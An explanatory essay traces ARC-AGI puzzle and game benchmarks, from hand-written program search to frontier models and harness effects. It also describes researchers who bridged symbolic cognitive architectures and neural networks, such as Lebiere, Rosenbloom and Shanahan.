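Each puzzle starts with a few examples, each a pair of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of every pair has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines close into loops. The second grid is the same, except that the black cells inside the loops are yellow. The solver then gets a new grid of green lines and, without being told the rule, has to produce its partner with every cell correct. Most people see the rule quickly, but it isn't trivial for a machine, because whether a cell is inside a loop depends on the whole loop. Minsky and Papert's perceptrons failed at a similar problem because each of their tests covered only a small patch.

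Every puzzle has a different rule, so programmers cannot write the rules in advance, and a network has only a handful of examples to learn from. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what ARC Prize, the foundation that has run the contests since 2024, calls core knowledge, such as counting and simple geometry. The foundation keeps the final test puzzles secret and allows two guesses at each. Two people who tried the original secret set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

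### From hand-written operations to generated programs

Johan Sokrates Wind won the first contest, held on the data-science site Kaggle in 2020, without a neural network. Wind wrote about 140 operations on grids, such as cropping and reflecting, and a program tried chains of them until it found one that reproduced the examples. With suitable operations, a chain of three would solve the puzzle about loops by flooding the black area with grey from the edge of the grid, turning the remaining black cells yellow, and turning the grey back to black. But every extra step multiplies the number of possible chains by 140. There are about 2.7 million chains of three and nearly 400 million chains of four, the longest Wind's program tried. The program solved about 20% of the secret puzzles.

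No neural network came close at the time, but the result was less impressive for program search than it seemed, because nearly half of the test could be solved with computing power more than reasoning. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the secret puzzles by this kind of brute force.

In 2024 researchers began using language models to write the programs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples and kept those that got the examples right. This solved 50% of a sample of public puzzles. GPT-4o must have narrowed the search enormously, because random Python would almost never solve a puzzle in 5,000 attempts. The Python interpreter then weeded out the model's many mistakes with very little computation. A reader's objection on the organisation's blog, that anyone who needs 5,000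 programs to solve one puzzle is relying more on luck than on reasoning, therefore goes too far.

The leading teams in that year's contest mainly used another method, test-time training, in which a network trains briefly on the puzzle's own examples before predicting the answer grid directly. Rotating and reflecting three pairs of grids produces 24 training examples, and swapping colours produces many more. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the record rose from 33% to 55.5%. Entrants on a separate track could use the largest commercial models and a thousand times as much computing, but scored similarly.

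### o3 and a harder test

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 a puzzle, then raised its estimate to $200 based on the price of a similar model. Chollet guessed that o3 was searching for programs written in ordinary language, but OpenAI had not explained how it worked. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles but had not given it a list of grid operations like Wind's.

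ARC Prize released a second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It removed the puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of the new ones combine two or more rules. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle.

Methods that had worked on the first version of ARC did very badly on ARC-AGI-2. SOAR, which is unrelated to the cognitive architecture of the same name, retrains a language model on the record of its own search for programs, and had solved up to 52% of the original puzzles. Trelis' *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work on extending it to ARC-AGI-2, which ended with a score of 1.67%, or two puzzles in 120. Jeremy Berman scored 29.4% by switching from Python to instructions in English. His *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes how the language model Grok 4 wrote up to 40 sets of instructions for each puzzle.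 The model also had to follow the instructions itself, since no interpreter can run English.

NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest. It scored 24.0% at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize lists the next two teams at 16.5% and 12.6%. NVARC first trained a small language model on a very large number of artificial puzzles, which other language models had produced by writing programs. It then used test-time training on the contest puzzles. Symbolic programs therefore helped make the training data, but the neural network predicted the answers.

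Entrants who could spend more did better. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, at a cost of $2.20 a puzzle. A system from the start-up Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro refine its own answers, scored 54% at $30 a puzzle.

### AlexNot, a solver without a neural network

By then hardly anyone was still entering purely symbolic programs. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built one, AlexNot, to find out how far it could get. It searches for the program that best compresses the examples. A short program that reproduces the answer grids is a compressed description of them. Mistakes count against a program because a full description would have to include the corrections.

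Suppose that the example answers to the puzzle about loops contain 300 cells, 12 of them yellow. Suppose also that it takes 5 bits to name an operation, 4 to name a colour and 9 to pick out a cell. These figures are invented, but they show how the comparison works:

- Listing the colour of every cell takes 300 × 4 = 1,200 bits.
- Copying the first grid and correcting the 12 yellow cells takes 5 + 12 × (9 + 4) = 161 bits.
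- Filling every loop with yellow takes 5 + 4 = 9 bits.

All three describe the examples perfectly, but only the shortest is any use on a new grid.

AlexNot finds its programs by variation and selection, as OpenCog's program learning does. Pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search. For instance, a matcher might detect that the two grids in each pair are always the same size, so the rule probably doesn't involve cropping. AlexNot keeps a range of candidate programs, weighted by plausibility, and a person can read any of them. Case and Danger designed the method, and Claude, a language model, helped with the code and research.

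AlexNot scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, solving 16 out of 120. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. At that rate, 240 puzzles would cost less than one cent, compared with $48 for NVARC. Case and Danger consider the score comparable to those of the top three teams of 2025. But those teams were tested on secret puzzles, whereas the designers of a symbolic system can study the public ones while deciding which operations to include.

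AlexNot needs less than five minutes of contest time, so Case and Danger also ran it together with NVARC. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. The right baseline is probably the 27.64% that IntuitionLabs lists for NVARC, which appears to be its score on the same leaderboard, rather than its final 24.0%. By that comparison, AlexNot added about four percentage points, or five puzzles in 120. This is a good gain for five minutes of computing, but it comes from pooling two solvers' answers, whereas in AlphaGeometry the network's proposals let the symbolic engine continue a proof it could not finish alone.

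### ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2026

Frontier models have since left both systems far behind.

| System | Test puzzles | Score | Cost or limit per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, 2025 | Private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Kaggle leaderboard | 31.53% | $0.42 limit |
| Winner of the 2026 contest | Private | 91.25% | $0.42 limit |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 93.8% | No contest limit |
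| Gemini 4 Carbon | Semi-private | 94.2% | No contest limit |
| GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% | No contest limit |

The last three scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a page the foundation updates as models appear. "Semi-private" puzzles are unpublished, but ARC Prize sends them to the companies' servers when it tests a model. The private puzzles stay on the contest's own computers, where entries run without internet access. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest limit as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

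*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed ARC Prize's target of 85% on the private puzzles in the contest results of December 4, and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The results largely ruled out an explanation one could still give at the start of 2026, that frontier models scored well only because they were so large and expensive.

Language agents had taken over program search in one of the top-ranked entries. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how they write and test programs in separate workspaces, while another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics processors for 12 hours. To fit a model with 176 billion weights onto the processors, Frieder removed parts of it and stored many of the remaining weights in three bits each.

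Greenblatt's GPT-4o system and the one Trelis described had also written programs and checked them against the examples. The main difference was probably the language model, which could now diagnose and repair failed programs. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices, none decisive on its own. Program search eventually reached the top of the contest, but with a trained network in place of the hand-written list of operations.

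### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs on each level compared with people who were new to the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that each level is weighted by its number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first.

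At first, even the best models scored very low on ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the top verified score as 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol held the record. OpenAI found the low score odd because Sol could finish a Pokémon game, and it traced much of the problem to the harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates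 that the average human tester scored 48%.

In September the effect was even larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a "provider adapter", which preserves the reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, it scored 99.9%. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

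Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is just as striking at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter gives the model memory but no strategy for the games, and the model's weights are the same in both columns. Astra hardly needed the extra effort when it had access to its earlier reasoning, and even maximum effort could not make up for losing that reasoning. Soar's architecture keeps working memory from one decision to the next. A language model relies on its scaffold for this, and a poor scaffold can make a capable model look as if it cannot learn.

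ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies' models alike, and that a future AGI should be able to succeed with only its own notes. The standard harness is a reasonable way to compare models, and it still separates the best of them: Faisal reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with the adapter, so a low standard score is poor evidence that a model cannot work out an unfamiliar game.

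Besides memory, Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as an executable program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with OpenAI's 38.3% for the same model with memory alone. Part of the difference may come from repeated attempts, because Zeng and colleagues took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher effort, and kept the better result. Still, explicit programs seem to have helped Sol a lot. Astra, a stronger model, reached 99.9% on the semi-private games without Schema, which fits the view that better models need less code to direct their reasoning but still need somewhere to store it.

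Astra also made up its own symbolic notation. In one game about adjustable mechanisms, its notes include "shorten8 to1", meaning to shorten the mechanism with colour 8 to a length of 1. When ARC Prize gave it a workspace for running code, Astra wrote a separate program for finding its way through a maze, then others for combat and for predicting patrol movements.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. The notes support the view that explicit symbols are useful for working out an unfamiliar system, but not the idea that people have to build them in, since Astra invented the notation during the games. Marcus also asked how robust the ability is, and the games are not evidence of how well it would hold up in messier settings.

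### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came close to a perfect score. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test this ability only in a limited setting, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result and every game has a fixed goal. An agent never has to decide which problem is worth solving or deal with people who change their minds.

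The efficiency score is narrow too. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of the levels. But the score counts only actions inside the game and leaves out the vast amount of material Astra learned from beforehand. Chollet argued in a 2019 paper that a measure of intelligence should take such prior knowledge and experience into account.

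Success on one kind of puzzle also doesn't reliably predict success on the next. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though its harness may explain part of the gap. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, which is meant to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

### Data, cost and combination

The highest scores all came from models trained on enormous amounts of data, so the fairest comparison for AlexNot's approach is with networks trained on very little. CompressARC also looks for the shortest description of a puzzle, but uses a neural network trained on that puzzle alone. It solved about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, with only seven million weights, solved about 8%. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, that reached 7% on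 ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot's 13.33% beats all three, so hand-written knowledge can make up for missing data. But Faisal reports that in 2026 a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, overtook AlexNot with 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

AlexNot's main advantage is its price, which is more than 5,000 times lower than NVARC's. Cheap search is useful for any puzzle it can solve, and it produces a program that people can check. But low cost doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length. A thousand times as much computing would let Wind's method search less than two steps deeper.

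The case for combining the approaches is stronger. In 2024, researchers trained two networks of the same design on the same problems, one to write programs and the other to predict the answer grid, and found that they solved different puzzles. Programs were better at exact calculation and at combining several rules, while direct prediction was better at patterns that are easier to see than to define. This helps explain why the AlexNot and NVARC pairing gained anything. The best entries of 2026 probably gained more from a closer arrangement, in which a network writes a program, an interpreter runs it and the network learns from the failure. Measuring the interpreter's contribution would require rerunning one of those entries with the same model and time limit but without code execution.

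## Researchers trained in both traditions

François Chollet wrote Keras, one of the most widely used deep-learning libraries, before he designed the ARC puzzles and argued for program search. Other people who tried to join symbols and networks had also worked on both. Crediting them with changing the field requires evidence that they applied something they learned in one tradition to the other, in a method or system that other people went on to use.

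### Lebiere and networks that grow

Christian Lebiere, one of the main developers of ACT-R, studied neural networks as a graduate student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon, according to his speaker biography from UQAM, a Montreal university. In 1990 he and Scott Fahlman published cascade-correlation, a training method in which the network adds its own inner units. Fahlman had also worked in the symbolic tradition, designing a parallel machine in the 1970s to store symbolic facts.

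With ordinary backpropagation, people choose the number of hidden units before training starts. Cascade-correlation starts with no hidden units and trains the output weights until the error stops falling. It then tries several candidate units and keeps the one whose output correlates most strongly with the remaining error. It freezes that unit's incoming weights, retrains the output weights and repeats the process. Each new unit receives the network's inputs and the outputs of all earlier hidden units.

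"Exclusive or", the problem that a single perceptron unit cannot solve, shows how the choice works. Without inner units, the best the network can do is to output 0.5 in all four cases. The error, output minus target, is 0.5 when the two inputs are the same and −0.5 when they differ. The score of a candidate is

*S = |Σ (V − mean V) × (E − mean E)|*

where *V* is the candidate's output, *E* is the error, and the sum runs over the four cases. A candidate that copies the first input scores 0. One that switches on only when both inputs are on scores 0.5, so the network keeps it. The output unit can then add the two inputs and subtract twice the new unit, which gives the right answer every time.

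Lebiere brought his knowledge of networks to ACT-R, where he and Anderson built the neural version that led to simpler rules and partial matching. This well-documented transfer went from networks to an architecture. Cascade-correlation cannot be evidence of influence in the other direction, because Lebiere developed it before he worked on ACT-R. DenseNet, a successful image network from 2017, also gives each layer the outputs of earlier ones, and "Densely Connected Convolutional Networks" acknowledges the resemblance to cascade-correlation. However, DenseNet's layers are all trained together, while cascade-correlation grows the network one unit at a time.

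Lebiere stayed at Carnegie Mellon, on the research faculty in psychology. Soar's publication list includes a 2026 paper on the Common Model of Cognition that he wrote with Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Andrea Stocco.

### Rosenbloom's route to Sigma

*In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025) gives a first-hand account of working between the camps. Rosenbloom became Allen Newell's student at Carnegie Mellon, but spent 1978–79 studying psychology at the University of California, San Diego. That year, Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton began the work there that revived neural networks. Hinton later served on Rosenbloom's thesis committee.

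In San Diego, Rosenbloom started XAPS, a series of rule systems in which a neural-like activation flowed between symbols. He found that the activation occasionally produced results that looked like magic, but usually produced an uncontrollable mess. He came to think it needed either the discipline of probability theory or a learning method such as backpropagation.

Rosenbloom tried out chunking in the second version of XAPS. The third version dropped activation and turned chunking into a mechanism for any kind of task, which became Soar's way of learning. Chunking grew out of work with Newell on how people speed up with practice. In its simple form, their law is

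*T = B × N^−α*

where *T* is the time taken on attempt number *N*, *B* is the time taken on the first attempt, and *α* sets the rate of improvement. If *α* is 0.5, a task that first takes 10 seconds will take 5 seconds on the fourth attempt and 1 second on the hundredth. Chunking explains the improvement by combining a series of rule firings into a single rule. So the most influential idea from Rosenbloom's mixed training came from experimental psychology, and he made it general only after removing the neural part.

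By the late 1990s he could see no way to extend Soar while keeping it simple, and he left architecture research for about a decade. He returned to build Sigma, which replaces Soar's rule memory with factor graphs, a kind of probabilistic graphical model. A factor graph splits a large calculation over many variables into small tables, each involving only a few variables.

Suppose a robot has to put away an object, and a table of probabilities from its camera gives 0.6 for a mug, 0.3 for a bowl and 0.1 for a plate. A second table contains a 1 for each correct pairing of object and place (mug and cupboard, bowl and cupboard, plate and rack) and a 0 for every other pairing. The program multiplies the tables and adds the results for each place. The cupboard gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the rack gets 0.1. The second table is a rule written in numbers, and the robot can use it without first deciding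 whether the object is a mug or a bowl.

A layer of a neural network also multiplies and adds, so Sigma needed only limited extensions to run one. People wrote Sigma's code and the structure of its graphs, and the system learned the numbers by gradient descent, the method used with backpropagation that changes them in small steps to reduce error. Soar's developers added separate modules for facts, past episodes and imagery, whereas Sigma handled all three with one long-term memory, which it also used to recognise speech and map a robot's surroundings. Sigma combines the two traditions much more closely than SAL, in which hand-written rules call a separate network.

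But Sigma never learned new rules from experience. Rosenbloom tried for years to add chunking and failed, so Sigma lacked the ability that Soar's defenders value most. Its most promising use was for virtual humans in simulations, but his colleague Volkan Ustun later turned to other methods, including reinforcement learning, to teach characters basic behaviour. Rosenbloom retired in 2022 and does not expect to work on Sigma again. He also says that controlled experiments were only a small part of the evidence he used to judge his architectures, which makes it hard to tell how much the closer combination improved performance.

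### A broader definition of symbols

Rosenbloom also tried to repair the theory his teacher had helped to found. Newell and Simon had claimed that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system, but the success of neural networks had made that look doubtful. In *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, Rosenbloom (2023) reduces a symbol to an atom, which contains no smaller symbols and differs from other atoms. A symbol may also combine with others, stand for something, name a procedure or carry a number, but it need not. He proposes instead that "hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action", where "hybrid" means that symbols can have numbers attached.

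On this definition, an ordinary neural network is a hybrid symbol system. Each unit is a symbol, and its activation is the number attached to it. A link joins two units into a small structure and has its own attached number, the weight. The link represents multiplication by that weight. A pattern across the input units can stand for a word, but the units inside the network have no such fixed meaning.

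A generally intelligent network with no expressions that designate anything would count against Newell and Simon's hypothesis but in favour of Rosenbloom's. Rosenbloom intended this result, but it makes his claim of necessity very hard to refute, since almost any program that stores numbers in separate places qualifies. The only possible exception he mentions is that intelligence might depend on quantum effects.

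His list of optional properties is more useful because researchers can check which of them a system has. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they found attention heads in language models that represent variables. Their result holds whether or not single units count as symbols.

Rosenbloom makes the more specific claim that a cognitive architecture needs numbers as well as symbols. A purely symbolic system could in principle simulate any numerical calculation. But if a mind has to weigh probabilities as fast as it applies rules, a simulation built out of rules would be too slow, so the numbers must be part of the architecture. The histories of ACT-R and Soar fit this claim, since their designers added numbers to both.

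In *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings* (2026), Rosenbloom, now a professor emeritus at the University of Southern California, describes the rise of neural networks as a paradigm shift within AI and cognitive science. He argues that the dispute could have split these fields into separate disciplines, but that both eventually became more accepting of other approaches.

### Shanahan and learned symbols

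Murray Shanahan started out in logic. One of his main subjects was the frame problem, the difficulty of stating what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. According to his Imperial College London profile, he joined DeepMind in 2017 and is a principal research scientist there as well as a professor at Imperial.

Shortly before that move, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, built a small hybrid system that learned its own symbols. It played a game in which the player moves around a screen, gaining a point for each cross and losing one for each circle. The system used a convolutional network trained on 5,000 unlabelled images of the game. It treated the places where the network responded most strongly as objects, and sorted them into types by comparing the responses.

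The program then tracked each object from frame to frame with a hand-written formula that combined closeness, how likely the object was to have changed type, and the number of neighbouring objects. For closeness, an object one step from its old position scored 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and one three steps away scored 0.25. The program described the scene by the positions of nearby objects relative to each other, and used reinforcement learning to learn which moves led to reward.

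A description such as "a cross just to the right of the player" applies anywhere on the screen. When the objects started in random places, the hybrid did far better than a purely neural system. It was an early prototype, though, with three simple shapes on a plain background and several thresholds and weights set by hand.

Later work took from symbolic AI the idea of representing objects and relations, and trained neural networks to learn those representations. In *Reconciling deep learning with symbolic artificial intelligence* (2019), Garnelo and Shanahan proposed that deep learning should discover objects and relations in raw data and represent them in a form that other processes can use. *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture* (2019), which they wrote with colleagues, describes a network that uses attention to pick out pairs of objects and learns how to compare them.

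This is a clear transfer of ideas into research papers, but the ideas are much harder to connect to the systems that made DeepMind famous. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol before Shanahan arrived, and AlphaProof's design came from AlphaZero. Shanahan's recent papers, listed in ML Anthology's *Shanahan, Murray*, are largely about neural networks and language models. One from 2025 describes a search for causal models of the world inside transformers that solve mazes.

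### Sumers, Yao and the language agents

Theodore Sumers and Shunyu Yao wrote CoALA at Princeton with Karthik Narasimhan and the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths. CoALA describes language agents in terms borrowed from Soar. Griffiths has the broadest background of the four. He heads Princeton's AI Lab, and his 2026 book treats rules and symbols as one of three main approaches to formalising thought, according to New Books Network's *Tom Griffiths, "The Laws of Thought"*.

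Sumers and Yao had not built cognitive architectures, so "trained in both traditions" overstates their background. They knew language models from their own research and used the older work to organise a new field. Yao and colleagues had already published ReAct, the loop that other builders copied, in 2022, a year before CoALA.

Sumers then joined Anthropic, where he worked on Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude without exposing their private conversations. Yao went to OpenAI in 2024 and worked on its agents, and Tencent named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. People who knew the older literature were now working at companies that build large models, but this does not show that the literature changed the models. In a 2025 essay, *The Second Half*, Yao attributed the success of recent agents to large-scale training on language, combined with reasoning and acting. He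 argued that the knowledge gained from that training mattered more than the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Chollet's two separate contributions

Chollet has had the most visible effect on practice. Keras, which he released in 2015, lets a programmer define a network layer by layer in a few lines of code, and Google built it into TensorFlow, its deep-learning software. Keras made deep learning easier to use but contains no symbolic theory of mind, and Chollet wrote it before he became known for promoting program search.

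Chollet's second contribution, the ARC puzzles, changed what companies measure. The contests drew attention to program search, though trained networks wrote the programs in the later entries that used it. Chollet left Google in late 2024 and founded Ndea with Mike Knoop, who also helped to found ARC Prize. Ndea plans to use deep learning to guide the search for programs, which would combine his two lines of work in one system.

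### Meetings and moves between the camps

Individual careers are weak evidence, because people who worked on both sides are easy to pick out in hindsight. The citation study by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières traced the two camps' influence but did not test whether people who moved between them had an unusual effect. Meetings are a rough measure of who was talking to whom.

In October 2023 Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom, Stocco and David Reitter held a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on joining cognitive architectures to generative models. About 60 people took part, most of them from the architecture side, according to the report by Colter, Laird and colleagues. The talks described four ways to make the connection:

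- **Offline.** An architecture queries a language model for knowledge, as in STARS, or produces behaviour on which to train one, as in LLM-ACTR.
- **Modular.** The language model becomes one part of the architecture, usually a long-term memory that the architecture can read but not change.
- **System-level.** Several generative models supply different functions of the architecture.
- **Unification.** Neural networks implement the architecture itself, as Lebiere and Anderson had attempted in 1993.

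When the participants designed systems for sample problems, they often had the architecture check the language model's output. They argued that language models could not reason through their answers and revise them. Reasoning models have since largely overturned that objection.

The organisers saw a "mirror convergence", in which generative models had gained features, such as attention, that resemble parts of cognitive architectures. The resemblance does not show where those features came from, and the attendance suggests that interest was mainly one-sided. Some of the papers came from people close to the organisers. Oscar Romero, who was first author on one, had been a postdoctoral researcher with Lebiere, and Joshi and Ustun had worked on Sigma with Rosenbloom.

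Reitter is a clearer case of movement. He was a postdoctoral researcher with Lebiere from 2008 to 2012, according to *Christian Lebiere*, a page on Neurotree, an online record of academic mentoring. By the time of the symposium report, he was a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. His hiring does not show what effect he had on the company's models.

### Where the breakthroughs came from

The two most important networks of the period had other origins. The 2012 image network combined convolution, backpropagation and fast graphics chips. Convolutional networks were based partly on research on animal vision, but not on production rules or decision cycles. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and its attention mechanism developed from earlier translation networks.

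Rosenbloom's memoir supports this side of the argument. He writes that much of the neural-network community considered architectures irrelevant, along with any symbol processing that didn't emerge from a network. He also faults architecture researchers, his own side, for being slow to absorb the deeper lessons of probabilistic AI. Even the Common Model struggled to keep people's attention. Its mailing list had about 270 members, but all eight working groups became inactive, probably because the project was a side interest for most participants.

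David Rumelhart is the best example of a researcher with both backgrounds who changed what AI could do, though he is seldom counted among the builders of hybrid systems. In the 1970s he worked with Peter Lindsay and Donald Norman to model human memory as a symbolic network of facts. He then helped revive neural networks, mainly through his 1986 work on backpropagation. But he succeeded by abandoning explicit symbols, so his success is weak evidence that the two traditions had to be combined.

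The influence of cognitive architectures is easiest to find in the terms people use to describe language agents, such as "working memory" and "episodic memory". Good memory can also greatly improve an agent's results, as GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but OpenAI found that improvement by examining the test harness. Engineers can reach the same solution as Soar's designers without learning it from them, as many of the agent builders in Fan and Lan's comparison seem to have done.
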